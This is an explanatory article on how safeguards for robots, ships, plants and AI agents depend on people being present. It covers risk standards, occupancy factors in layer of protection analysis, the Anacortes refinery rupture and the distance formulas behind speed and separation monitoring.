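# Safeguards that depend on human presence and what happens when humans leave

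## Four ways a safeguard can depend on people

A safeguard is any device, rule or human task that prevents harm or makes it less severe. Many safeguards on machines, vehicles and AI systems depend on people. Some exist only because a person might get hurt, and others work only because a person carries them out, for example by watching a machine and stopping it when it sounds wrong. When automation moves people away from the machine, often for good reasons, some of its safeguards stop working or stop mattering, even if nobody decided that they should.

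### A robot cell after hours

A fairly ordinary factory cell illustrates the problem. A robot arm lifts steel parts into a machine tool, which cuts them under a stream of oil, and lifts them out again. A fence surrounds the arm except on the side where pallets come in. The gate in the fence has an interlock, a device that prevents a hazardous action unless a condition holds; here, the robot cannot run by itself unless the gate is shut. On the open side, a laser scanner near the floor detects anyone walking up, and the arm slows and then stops. A worker who goes inside to teach the robot a new movement carries a handheld control, and the arm moves only while the worker holds its switch in the right position. A red stop button is by the gate. The machine tool has its own carbon dioxide fire suppression, and a network cable connects the robot's controller to the office. Much of this equipment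 appears in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, wrote for its inspectors.

Safety engineers call a possible source of harm a hazard, and the obvious one here is the moving arm. Exposure is how often and for how long people are where a hazard can reach them. It is close to zero during normal production and much higher when somebody goes in to clean or repair. A safety function is something the control system must do to keep the risk acceptable, such as stopping the arm when the gate opens.

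When the last worker goes home at six in the evening, the robot keeps running until morning. The scanner still works but detects nobody, so the arm moves at full speed all night. The handheld control hangs unused. The stop button still works, but nobody is there to press it or to smell scorched oil. The fire suppression will work if the worker who cleaned the machine that afternoon remembered to unblock it. Anyone who could break into the controller over the network during the day can still do so at night.

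So the protection around this cell changed at six o'clock without anyone touching a setting. Part of the change is harmless, since a fast robot endangers no one when no people are near it, but part of it is a loss. Wherever people leave a machine or software to run alone, someone has to work out which protections lapse for good reason, which lapse by mistake, and which stay.

### What each safeguard needs from people

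The scanner protects people who are present. OSHA describes the usual two-stage form of this method, speed and separation monitoring. The robot slows when someone enters an outer detection zone, stops before contact if the person comes closer, and resumes once everyone has left. A formula for the protective separation distance determines how close is too close. OSHA says this method is often combined with limits on contact force, so that the robot runs fast with no workers nearby and slows to a speed at which a bump would be tolerable when somebody is there. Similarly, when someone teaches a robot by hand, the arm may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second so that the person can get out of the way, a limit that has no purpose when nobody is there.

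That holds only if the space is empty, and the machine has to establish this somehow. OSHA accepts an automatic restart from a monitored standstill, in which the robot keeps its power but does not move, only where the system can assure that no workers remain in the space. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, and lists a start and restart interlock among the safety functions that are new in 2025. It also reports that the new edition drops the term "collaborative robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the application, meaning the robot together with its tool, its workpiece, its program and the equipment around it. This change is useful here too, because whether a robot needs to slow down for people depends on where it stands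 and who can walk up to it, not on its model.

A robot cell's stop button protects people only if someone presses it. Watching, listening, inspecting and approving also require a person, and fire extinguishers, warning lights and horns do nothing unless someone uses or heeds them. Even the most automatic parts of the cell need occasional checks by a person, which are easy to overlook because they are infrequent. OSHA expects employers to keep checking how quickly a robot stops, and it recommends comparing checksums (short codes computed from the safety settings) to see whether anything has changed since the last inspection.

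When people leave, the hazards they were watching for remain. NFU Mutual's *Fire Safety Guide for the Operation of Unattended Machinery*, a British insurer's advice to its business customers, says that many accidental fires start in empty premises, where nobody detects the fault soon after ignition and the fire can grow fast. The insurer, which has an interest in caution but also pays for the fires, recommends replacing the missing person's functions with equipment. An automatic alarm should alert nominated staff through a remote receiving centre, and every primary safety device should have a second, independent cut-out as a backup.

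The switch on the handheld control works the other way round, because a person's absence triggers it. Engineers call it an enabling device. The usual type has three positions, and the arm moves only while the worker holds the middle one. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing harder, because a worker may drop the control or clench it in alarm. This type of safeguard cannot carry over into unattended operation, since the machine would never move with nobody holding the switch. Whoever wants the machine to run alone has to bypass the switch, remove it, or use a mode that doesn't need it. The robot cell has an automatic mode, in which the fence and the gate interlock protect people instead. This is sound as long as they fully replace the switch, but taping the switch down in the middle position with the gate open removes its protection without replacing it.

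The safeguards in the remaining group, fire suppression, containment and network security, do not depend on anyone's presence. OSHA's catalogue of robot hazards includes burning hydraulic fluid, electrical overloads and parts flung from a failed gripper or grinding wheel, all of which can occur with nobody nearby. According to *Machining centre*, a fact sheet from WorkSafe, New Zealand's workplace regulator, grilles and vision panels must be able to contain a thrown tool. If an inspection finds them too weak and they are not upgraded, the owner must restrict the speed or weight of the turning parts.

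This is also a speed limit, but it has a different basis from the one that applies while a worker stands beside the arm. An empty building is a good reason to raise the arm's limit but not the machine tool's. Even if a panel mainly protects people on the other side of it, a broken cutter can also go through a hydraulic hose, and at night no one will see the leak.

Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 robot standard requires an assessment of cyber threats, which the 2011 edition did not mention. If the assessment finds that an attack could create a safety risk, the manufacturer must add measures such as user authentication and encrypted communication. An intruder on the network can be in another country. If anything, an empty cell needs this protection more, since nobody is there to notice when the arm starts moving strangely.

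### One device, several jobs

Sorting safeguards would be easy if each device had one job. Few do, and most of the trouble with removing people starts here.

ISO (2006) defined an emergency stop as a function that a single human action sets off to avert or reduce hazards to persons, damage to machinery or damage to work in progress. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the current edition of the same standard, leaves out machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A machine that runs alone may fit that exception as far as injuries go, but the machine and its work can still be damaged. An emergency stop button doesn't protect them when nobody is there to press it. At night the cell needs a different trigger for the same stop, such as a sensor that cuts the power when the lubricating oil runs low.

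The fence also has a second purpose. ISHN's *Machine safeguarding for robotics*, a trade magazine article, treats fencing as the primary means of keeping people away from a robot, but adds that curtains on the fence can keep debris inside the perimeter and shield workers from welding glare. If a company turns the hall into a space that no one enters during production and removes the inner fences because there is no one to keep out, it also removes the debris barrier.

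The scanner's second job is less obvious. OSHA's glossary describes a presence-sensing device as one that detects intrusion by workers, robots or other objects. At night, that might be a mobile robot that has taken a wrong turn or a pallet that has slid off its stack. Whether the scanner would prevent a collision with either depends on how the integrator set it up, so a company should at least check this before switching it off at night to avoid false stops.

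Carbon dioxide fire suppression protects the machine but endangers people. DGUV's *Fire on machine tools* (2020), a leaflet from the German accident insurers, warns of suffocation once the gas makes up 5% of the air, and tells workers never to enter the interior of a machine without first blocking the suppression system. The system should therefore be blocked while someone is inside and active when the machine runs. A forgotten block does no harm while the machine is idle, but if the machine then runs unattended, it has no automatic fire protection and nobody is there to call for help. An interlock that stops the machine from starting automatically while the block is in place would prevent this.

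In each of these cases, someone correctly decides that one of a device's jobs is unnecessary when nobody is there, then wrongly concludes that the whole device is unnecessary. The opposite error is to keep a safeguard when there is nobody to protect, such as limiting a robot to 250 millimetres per second in an empty building. This tends to waste money more than it reduces safety.

### For a moment, for a shift, for good

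How long people stay away, and whether anyone expects them back, decides what has to take their place.

When a worker steps out of the cell briefly to fetch a tool, nothing needs replacing. The protection for people has to be back in place the instant the worker returns, without anyone having to remember it, and the main danger is that the machine restarts while someone is still inside. This is one reason repair crews use lockout, physically locking the power supply in the off position so that it stays off even when they take a break.

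Leaving for a shift is different, because something else has to do people's tasks for some hours. IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971), from the United Nations shipping agency, covers engine rooms that the crew leaves empty for part of the voyage. Because the watchkeeper can no longer detect the start of something dangerous by sight, smell, touch and hearing, it calls for automatic alarms, controls and instruments to compensate. Its measures include fire detectors that monitor themselves for faults, drainage wells large enough for the longest unattended period, and machinery that shuts itself down after a serious malfunction.

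IMO did not count remote supervision alone as presence. An engineer in an adjoining control room counted as present only if the room gave an effective view of the machinery and somebody physically inspected it at reasonable intervals. The measures that stood in for the crew still assumed that qualified people could answer the alarms, and the ship had to carry enough crew to return to a manned engine room if the alarms or controls failed. A sailor alone in the engine room needed a way to signal to an attended station that they were there and well, so that others would have reason to check if the signals stopped.

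IMO's aim was that removing the watchkeeper should not make the ship less safe, as far as was reasonable and practicable. The New Zealand Gazette's *Maritime Safety Regulations* of 1989 were firmer, requiring safety equivalent to that of a ship with a manned engine room. The same test would suit the robot cell, and it is harder to meet than "nobody can get hurt". Factories that run at night are in a similar position. Siemens, which sells software for such plants, describes in *Lights-out factory* people who oversee the dark factory from elsewhere and receive alerts. It also concedes that running entirely without people gets harder as the number of different products grows, and suggests a "lights-sparse" floor where only some areas are unstaffed.

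In other systems, people are permanently absent by design. A driverless metro has no driver who will return in the morning to investigate an odd noise. IEC's *Railway applications* (2009), the international standard for such trains, covers only what has to compensate for the missing driver or attendants. The contents list in SIST's *Railway applications* (2010), the Slovenian edition of the same standard, reads like a list of a driver's duties, each matched with a device or rule: obstacle detection, door supervision, smoke detection, emergency call points and control-centre staff. It also lists who must be protected: passengers, staff, emergency services and the public, with property under a separate heading. The passengers still need protection even though the driver is gone. In the robot cell at night, the people who provide protection and the people who need it leave at the same time,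 which makes the two groups easy to confuse.

An AI agent, meaning an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands on a computer, is even less like the fenced robot. If it deletes the wrong database, the damage is the same whether or not anyone is at the desk. Its safeguards are mostly things people do, such as answering a permission prompt before an action runs, or barriers that hold whether or not anyone is there, such as limits on which files and networks it can reach. The robot can speed up when people leave because there is no one nearby to hurt, but an empty office doesn't make it safe to give the agent more freedom, because the person who left was there to check its work and was never in physical danger from it.

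## How the presence of people enters a risk calculation

Machinery standards mostly treat risk as risk to people, so if nobody can come near a hazard, the calculated risk is zero. A designer therefore often needs no special permission to leave a safeguard off a machine that runs unattended. How far to trust the calculation depends on what the standard counts as harm and on whether people really stay away when something goes wrong.

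### What counts as harm

ISO 12100 (2010), ISO's general standard for designing safe machinery, defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health". Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The standard defines a hazardous situation as a "circumstance in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard", and it does not cover damage to domestic animals, property or the environment.

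Under these definitions, a robot arm swinging in a sealed, empty hall is still a hazard because it could injure someone. But designers estimate risk for each hazardous situation, and a hazardous situation exists only when someone is within reach. With nobody there, designers have no risk to estimate, so they have no reason under this standard to add a safeguard.

The same logic determines which controls need a reliability target. In an October 2025 draft of the next edition, ISO defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase the risk. The sensor that cuts the robot cell's power at night when the lubricating oil runs low is not a safety function in this sense if its failure could ruin only the machine. In that case the standard does not require anyone to work out how reliable the sensor should be, and leaves that decision to the owner.

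Other documents define harm more broadly. ISO/IEC Guide 51 advises committees that write safety standards. IADC's *Harm*, a drilling industry glossary entry, reproduces the guide's 2014 definition, which covers injury, damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. The 1999 definition, given in Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, differs only in specifying "physical" injury. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses the 1999 wording. Another Electropedia entry covers persons, property and livestock but not the environment.

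ISO 12100 can be narrower because a note in the guide, which appears in BSI's *Safety aspects*, allows standards to cover only people, people and property, or people, property and the environment.

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which applies from January 2027, has wider aims. It is meant to protect people's health and safety, domestic animals and property where appropriate, and the environment where applicable. But its annex of detailed requirements defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so most of a manufacturer's duties still concern people. If a fire burns down a hall with nobody in it, the damage falls within the regulation's stated aims but outside an ISO 12100 assessment.

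ISO put a further draft of its revision to a twelve-week ballot in July 2026. Extracts in *ISO/DIS 12100.3 / DIS ballot initiated 20.07.2026* (2026), a notice from the Italian publisher Certifico, show that the people-only definition remains. They also include a note, absent from the 2010 scope, that the same process can be equally effective for assessing risks to animals, property and the environment. This use is optional, but a company that plans to run machines overnight could repeat the assessment with the building and stock in place of the workers. In that second assessment, an empty hall would not lower the risk.

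### How lower exposure lowers the required reliability

A safety function's required reliability depends on the risk that people would face without the function. Exposure to the hazard is one part of that risk. ISO lists the other parts as how severe the harm could be, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether people could avoid or limit the harm. To judge exposure, designers consider why and how people need to enter the hazard zone, how often they enter, how long they stay and how many are exposed. They must include everyone whose exposure they can reasonably foresee, during loading, cleaning and fault-finding as well as normal production.

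ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, uses a risk graph with three either-or choices. The designer decides whether an injury would be slight or serious (permanent or fatal), whether people are exposed rarely and briefly, or often or for long periods, and whether a person could avoid the harm. The answers determine which of five performance levels applies, from a (least demanding) to e (most demanding).

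| Injury | Exposure | Required level if a person could avoid the harm | Required level if a person hardly could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare and short | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Rare and short | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

Changing exposure from frequent to rare always lowers the required level by one. A drop from level e to level d raises the limit on dangerous failures tenfold, from an average of one in ten million hours to one in a million hours.

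Suppose a worker reaches into the path of a fast, heavy arm every few minutes to load parts. An injury would be serious, exposure is frequent and escape is unlikely, which gives level e. If a conveyor takes over the loading and the worker goes in only once a shift to clear a jam, the level falls to d. ISO's draft lists such automated loading and unloading under inherently safe design, which designers should try before guards and warnings.

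Under the usual threshold, exposure can count as rare if people enter no more than once every 15 minutes and spend no more than a twentieth of the operating time inside. This is generous, since it allows up to 72 minutes of exposure a day for a machine that runs around the clock.

The risk graph has no branch for the case where nobody is present. Its lowest exposure grade covers both someone who enters once a year and someone who spends an hour a day inside. To drop the safety function, the designer has to go back a step and show that no hazardous situation can arise. This is nearly impossible over the life of a machine, since somebody has to install, clean and repair it. It is more realistic for a single hazard in a single mode, such as the arm's movement during automatic production behind a locked gate.

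The risk calculation also depends on what keeps people out. ISO tells designers to take into account that organisational measures and training are less reliable than proven technical measures. A lock is therefore stronger evidence that the hall is empty at night than a rota showing that nobody works then.

Until recently, designers of robot cells had less use for such distinctions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required performance level d for safety-related control functions in general. It also required category 3, an architecture in which no single fault may disable the function. The 2025 edition largely abandons this blanket rule. Its second part, for companies that build robots into complete cells, lists almost every conceivable safety function with a default level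 for each:

- An emergency stop needs level c.
- A protective stop, such as a gate or scanner triggers, needs level d.
- The enabling device and the speed limit of 250 millimetres per second also need level d.

In the first part, for robot manufacturers, the level depends on the class of robot, as Hartmann and colleagues report.

Designers can adopt the default reliability level for a safety function or depart from it after a more comprehensive risk assessment, which requires more documentation. In SICK's *Interview on the new robot standard ISO 10218* (2025), Markus Bechtel, an engineer at the sensor manufacturer, describes tables in the standard that help designers grade severity, exposure, probability and avoidability. A company can use these tables to argue that people hardly ever enter a particular robot cell and that one of its safety functions may therefore be less reliable than the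 default.

But it still has to provide the function. For example, reduced speed is mandatory even for a robot that runs alone for all but a few hours a year, because somebody may be standing beside it during those hours. Bechtel also considers doing away with additional safety devices "not expedient in most cases", though SICK sells such devices and has a commercial interest in their use.

In September 2026 the European Commission listed the new edition as a harmonised standard under the current Machinery Directive, so a manufacturer who follows it can presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This gives a function-by-function argument about exposure some legal weight in Europe, which makes it more important to estimate exposure accurately.

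### The occupancy factor

Refineries and chemical plants often quantify risk with layer of protection analysis. Engineers start with how often a fault occurs and multiply by the probability that each independent safeguard fails to stop it. They also multiply by conditional modifiers, which are probabilities for circumstances such as the weather or a source of ignition. One modifier is the occupancy factor, the probability that somebody is in the danger area.

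If the result is above a target, the gap determines how good an additional safeguard has to be. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes how analysts express the missing risk reduction as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safeguard fails when it is needed. Chambers works for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

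An invented example shows how much depends on occupancy. A fault occurs 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The existing safeguard fails one time in ten. When it does, there is an explosion, and a person who is present dies in half the cases. The company's target is no more than 0.00001 deaths a year. If someone is always present, the calculation is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.005 deaths a year

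This is 500 times the target, so an additional safeguard has to reduce the risk 500-fold, failing at most once in 500 demands. Such safeguards are graded by safety integrity level, with level 1 covering reductions of roughly 10 to 100 times and level 2 covering 100 to 1,000 times.

| Probability that someone is present | Deaths per year without the additional safeguard | Reduction needed | Safety integrity level |
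|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 | 500-fold | 2 |
| 50% | 0.0025 | 250-fold | 2 |
| 10% | 0.0005 | 50-fold | 1 |
| 1% | 0.00005 | 5-fold | none |

If people are present 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes a day, the company no longer needs a safeguard with a safety integrity level by this calculation. It still has to reduce the risk fivefold, but a much simpler device will do. If nobody is ever there, it doesn't need a safeguard at all.

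Occupancy affects the number of deaths but not the number of explosions. The fault gets past the existing safeguard once a century whether or not anyone is nearby. Adding a 500-fold safeguard would reduce that to once in 50,000 years, and a 50-fold safeguard only to once in 5,000. Both designs meet the target for deaths, but the emptier plant, which has the 50-fold safeguard, explodes ten times as often. This difference doesn't count if harm means only harm to people. A company that also wants to protect the plant or the river next to it needs a separate calculation, with its own target and no occupancy factor.

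### When people come because something is wrong

Multiplying by 10%, the share of the day that people spend there, is correct only if their presence is unrelated to the fault. The calculation should use the probability that someone is there when the explosion happens, which can be very different.

Suppose the plant in the example is empty 90% of the time, but the fault sets off an alarm and someone goes to check. If that person arrives before the explosion in 44% of the cases when the plant was empty, someone is present in about half of all explosions. The risk must then be reduced 250-fold, which again requires a level 2 safeguard. A company that assumed a 10% chance of someone being present and installed a 50-fold safeguard would have 0.00005 expected deaths a year, five times its target. Even the best level 1 safeguard, which reduces risk 100-fold, is not enough if the probability of presence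 is above 20%.

Start-ups can have the same effect without an alarm, because an operator has to be there and the process is often less stable than in normal running. If half the faults occur during start-up, when somebody is always present, and the other half occur when occupancy is 10%, the true occupancy at the time of a fault is 55%. Analysts can avoid this mistake by calculating the risk during start-up separately, with an occupancy of 100%.

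*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* is British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield depot, where petrol overflowed from a tank and a cloud of vapour ignited. Analysts may use an occupancy factor for workers whose patrols or maintenance rounds take them out of the danger area for part of the shift. They should treat nearby homes as fully occupied, since the scenario assumes night-time conditions, and include cleaners and security guards who may be in offices outside normal hours. They cannot treat presence as independent of the accident if filling a tank requires an operator, or if the emergency response requires operators to investigate.

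The guidance also explains that investigating a leak is dangerous because a worker who smells petrol probably can't tell where it is coming from without going to look. If procedures require operators to investigate leaks, more people can be near the vapour cloud after the overflow protection fails than their average whereabouts would suggest. Detecting and stopping an overflow must therefore not depend on anyone approaching the cloud.

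People at the depot also reduce the risk, because they may see an overflow and act on it. Analysts who use night-time occupancy should therefore test a daytime case too, when more people are in danger but someone is more likely to notice the overflow. A company that withdraws its night patrol has to lower both the occupancy and the chance that someone discovers the overflow in time. If it lowers only the occupancy, the calculation will understate the risk.

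The guidance limits how much credit analysts can give these human checks. They may count regular checks that have a formal procedure and time set aside for them, but not occasional checks. If an operator's mistake starts the accident, the most cautious assumption is that the same operator will also fail to respond correctly to the alarm. These warnings had a basis in practice. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* found problems in the industry's early studies after Buncefield, including uncertain occupancy figures, overly optimistic estimates of human error and human tasks whose benefit analysts had counted twice.

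An accident at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, shows how far the actual presence of workers can differ from what is documented. On 2 April 2010, workers were finishing the start-up of three heat exchangers after cleaning. At half past midnight, an exchanger in the neighbouring bank, which had stayed in service, burst. Hydrogen and naphtha at more than 500 degrees Fahrenheit (260 °C) escaped and ignited, killing seven workers. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014) attributes the rupture to cracking and weakening of the steel by hot, high-pressure hydrogen.

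The written procedure called for one outside operator. But the exchangers often leaked during start-up, and sometimes caught fire, so extra people were usually there to deal with leaks. Some of the valves also took more than a hundred turns by hand to open fully. That night a supervisor had asked five additional operators to help. CSB found that supervisors often borrowed one to four people from other units for this job, and that Tesoro had never assessed the risk of doing so. Less than two months before that night, a hazard review had judged the "administrative controls" to be in place and effective, but CSB found none that limited the number of people present.

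The leaks did not cause the rupture. When a commenter on the draft report objected that the investigators were mixing unrelated events, CSB replied that fewer people there would not have prevented the rupture but would have reduced the number of deaths. Anacortes is therefore a weaker example than an alarm that draws people towards the fault that kills them. If the exchanger was just as likely to burst on any other night, a yearly average would have been good enough, provided it included the people who turned up for start-ups. But CSB quotes the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry organisation, as saying that many accidents happen during start-up and other non-routine work. To the extent that this is true of a plant, a yearly average is wrong even if it includes those people.

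The risk depends on how many people are present as well as whether anyone is there. If seven people are present and each is as likely to die as one person alone would be, the expected number of deaths is seven times as high, although the occupancy factor is still 100%. The number of people on the night shift may also be a poor guide to the possible toll. Another commenter passed on a refinery worker's statement that about 250 contractors had been within 50 feet of the exchanger twelve hours before it burst.

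The CSB suggested reducing the need for people to be there. If the leaks had been fixed and the start-up automated, one operator could have opened the main valves and left, while a colleague in the control room did the rest. Tesoro has since replaced the two banks with one, so nobody has to start up an exchanger beside another that is running.

For a factory or plant that runs unattended, an occupancy figure near zero is believable only if staff can diagnose a fault and shut the process down remotely. If a technician goes into the building to respond to an alarm, the calculation has to include that technician.

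## Robots that slow down and stop as a person approaches

An occupancy factor is a single estimate of how often someone will be near a machine. Speed and separation monitoring replaces that estimate with a continuous measurement of how far away people are. This lets people approach a fast robot without a fence in between, and the robot doesn't have to slow down when no one is near. But the protection fails if the sensors miss someone.

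### From detection to restart

When a worker walks towards the open side of a robot cell while the arm is moving at full speed, a sensor has to detect the worker before the arm can slow down or stop. Factories typically use light curtains or safety scanners that monitor fixed zones, according to *Safe physical HRI*, a study of human-robot interaction by Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019). *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, guidance by Marvel and Norcross from the US standards institute NIST, describes the equipment as external observer systems built into the cell. A robot therefore doesn't usually come with this safeguard, and a company that moves its robot to another hall has to set up the sensors again.

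The system then works out the shortest distance between any moving part of the robot and any person. A zone scanner detects only that something above a certain size has entered a zone. A depth camera measures how far away each point in its image is, so it can give the distance from each part of the arm to the worker's hands or head.

The safety system then compares the worker's distance from the robot with the protective separation distance, the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop before contact. The simplest arrangement uses fixed zones for slowing and stopping. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues, 2021) instead describes a system that adjusts the speed continuously, multiplying the planned speed by a factor between 0 and 1. It restricts only movement towards the worker, since an arm moving away can't hit them.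 Slowing down also shortens the protective separation distance, so a robot that slows early may not have to stop.

Resuming, the last step, calls for more caution than stopping, because a sensor that briefly loses track of a worker gives the same signal as it does when the worker leaves. In the system that Svarny and colleagues built, a command to slow or stop took effect at once, but a command to speed up first had to pass a filter meant to ensure that the person had left.

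Some manufacturers leave the decision to restart to a person. *Autonomy Demands Safety*, an article in the trade magazine Automation World, describes a remote emergency stop from the equipment maker IDEC that holds the machine still until someone resets it by hand, in case a worker is in a blind spot. This is a sensible precaution during the day, but at night, with nobody there to reset it, a robot that stops for a fallen pallet would stand idle until morning. Automatic restart avoids the delay but relies on the sensors alone to establish that the space is empty.

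### How close is too close

The protective separation distance has to cover everything that happens between detection and standstill. The usual formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on collaborative robots, and adds six distances:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- **S_h, human travel,** is how far the person can move towards the robot while it reacts and brakes.
- **S_r, robot travel during reaction,** is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
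- **S_s, stopping distance,** is how far it moves while braking.
- **C, intrusion distance,** is how far part of the body can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
- **Z_d** is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- **Z_r** is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

In this example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that moves at 1.0 metres per second. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake at constant deceleration. The intrusion distance is 0.20 metres, and the two uncertainties total 0.06 metres. The table compares this case with the same robot at twice the speed.

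| Distance in metres | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 |
| Robot travel during reaction | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.20 |
| Stopping distance | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 | 2.0 × 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.60 |
| Intrusion distance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both uncertainties | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| **Total** | **1.15** | **2.18** |

At the same deceleration, doubling the robot's speed doubles its braking time and quadruples its stopping distance. The person also walks farther during the longer braking time, which adds 0.48 metres to the total, slightly more than the 0.45 metres added by the longer stopping distance.

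If the system doesn't measure how fast people are moving, the default is a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. DGUV guidance uses the same speed for sensors that monitor a three-dimensional zone. This speed doesn't account for someone who runs. A person who crossed the 1.15-metre line at 3 metres per second would reach the arm while it was still moving.

Hartmann and colleagues report that the formulas have moved from the technical specification into Annex L of the second part of ISO 10218. That part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), lists the annex as normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply it. A similar method now appears in a standard for machinery in general, ISO (2024), which covers where to place safeguards and lists a clause on "speed and separation control" in its contents.

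The calculated distance protects people only while its inputs remain accurate. A robot holding a heavy part at the end of an outstretched arm takes longer to stop than the same robot with its arm folded and empty. Hartmann and colleagues note that robot manufacturers must now measure stopping time and distance at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and extension, unless the robot has a safety function that keeps its stopping time or distance within a set limit. If a company later fits a heavier gripper, a distance based on the old stopping data may be too short.

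Svarny and colleagues applied the formula to a real KUKA arm with a top speed of 1 metre per second that took 0.43 seconds to stop. The person's movement contributed 0.85 metres, the robot's movement before braking 0.10 and its movement while braking 0.22, for a total of 1.17 metres. They set the intrusion distance to zero because nobody could enter the workspace undetected, and allowed for the size of the person's body separately. They also assumed that the arm moved at half its top speed on average while braking, which they call a slight departure from the specification's very conservative demands. Assuming full speed until standstill would have raised the total to 1.38 metres.

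*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, a survey of short-range sensors by Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues (2021), gives a much shorter distance of 0.236 metres, before any allowance for the sensor. The calculation is for a UR10e arm with a maximum speed of 5 metres per second, a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 5 centimetres. These values are inconsistent. An arm that brakes evenly from 5 metres per second in 0.1 seconds travels 25 centimetres, which would raise the total to 0.436 metres. To stop within 5 centimetres in that time, it would have to start at no more than 1 metre per second. The survey describes the values as configurable safety parameters, and a designer who uses such settings in the formula should check that the robot can achieve them all at once.

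### When the sensors find nobody

The formula also works in reverse. Given the measured distance to a person, it yields the highest speed at which the robot could still stop in time. Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022), in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, write it as follows, where v_h is the person's speed, a the robot's deceleration, T its reaction time, S the measured distance and C now stands for all the fixed allowances:

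v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v_h

With the numbers from the first example, this gives:

| Distance to the nearest person | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 0.42 m or less | 0 |
| 0.75 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.15 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 2.18 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 5.00 m | 3.9 m/s |
| Nobody detected | No limit from the formula |

When the sensors detect nobody, the system has no distance on which to base a speed limit, so the robot may run as fast as its program and motors allow. This suits a cell that runs overnight, because the limit returns automatically when somebody walks in. But if the sensors miss a person, the robot may run just as fast, and an open cell has nothing else to keep them apart. In a fenced cell, the fence still separates workers from the robot if the gate sensor breaks.

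"Nobody detected" also means only that nobody is within the sensor's range. A scanner that reaches 1.15 metres is enough for the example robot when it moves at 1 metre per second. At 2 metres per second with the same scanner, a person 1.5 metres away would be too close but undetected. The robot can therefore run safely at full speed in an apparently empty space only if its sensors cover at least the protective separation distance for that speed, on every side from which people can approach.

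Sensors on the robot's own surface have a short range, which limits how fast the robot can move. Escaida Navarro and colleagues treat distances below about 50 centimetres as the proper range of such sensors. Even with no intrusion distance, the example robot could then safely move at little more than 0.4 metres per second, because a person might be standing just out of range.

Some systems predict where people will be as well as detecting where they are. Faroni and colleagues divide the workspace into small cubes, estimate the probability that a person will occupy each one, and choose the path with the shortest expected travel time, including slowdowns. A longer path around a worker can be quicker than a shorter one close to the worker. Cubes with zero probability add no delay. The planner treats people as standing still because their speed is hard to forecast.

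These simplifications are acceptable in a planner because a separate layer adjusts the robot's movement when somebody is close. Since that layer relies on detecting people, a detection error is more serious than a bad forecast, which only wastes time.

### How detection fails

One cause is occlusion, when something blocks the sensor's view. Escaida Navarro and colleagues point out that a camera's view of the workspace becomes more obstructed as a person nears the robot, and that this becomes a problem at roughly 50 centimetres. By then the example robot should have slowed to 0.13 metres per second. Losing sight of the person this late does little harm if the system stores their last detected position, but if it registers the loss as a departure, the arm speeds up right beside them. Occlusion is also dangerous when it hides someone from the start, such as a worker crouching behind a pallet,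 because the robot never slows.

Svarny and colleagues arranged their workspace to minimise occlusion, but still acknowledge that it could make the system misjudge the distance. They suggest using several sensors or a model of the human body to fill in hidden parts. They do not report how often their camera lost track of the person, so their results show that the method can work in a favourable setting but reveal little about its reliability on a crowded factory floor.

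A sensor with a clear view can also miss someone. According to Automation World, most current robots rely on laser scanners that monitor a single horizontal plane and can miss a person who isn't standing upright. The claim comes from an article about Sonair, which sells a three-dimensional ultrasonic alternative, but the geometry supports it. A beam at knee height passes over someone lying on the floor, who may have collapsed and be unable to move out of the way.

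Camera systems that use AI to recognise people have a different weakness, which is that they can miss someone who is there. The software that Svarny and colleagues used, OpenPose, locates points on the body such as the nose and wrists and gives each a confidence score. They discarded every point with a score below 0.6 because many of these were false detections. They chose this threshold by running the software on a scene with no people, so the test could not measure how often the threshold removes real people. They also tracked only the upper body and hips, assuming that the worker would behave normally.

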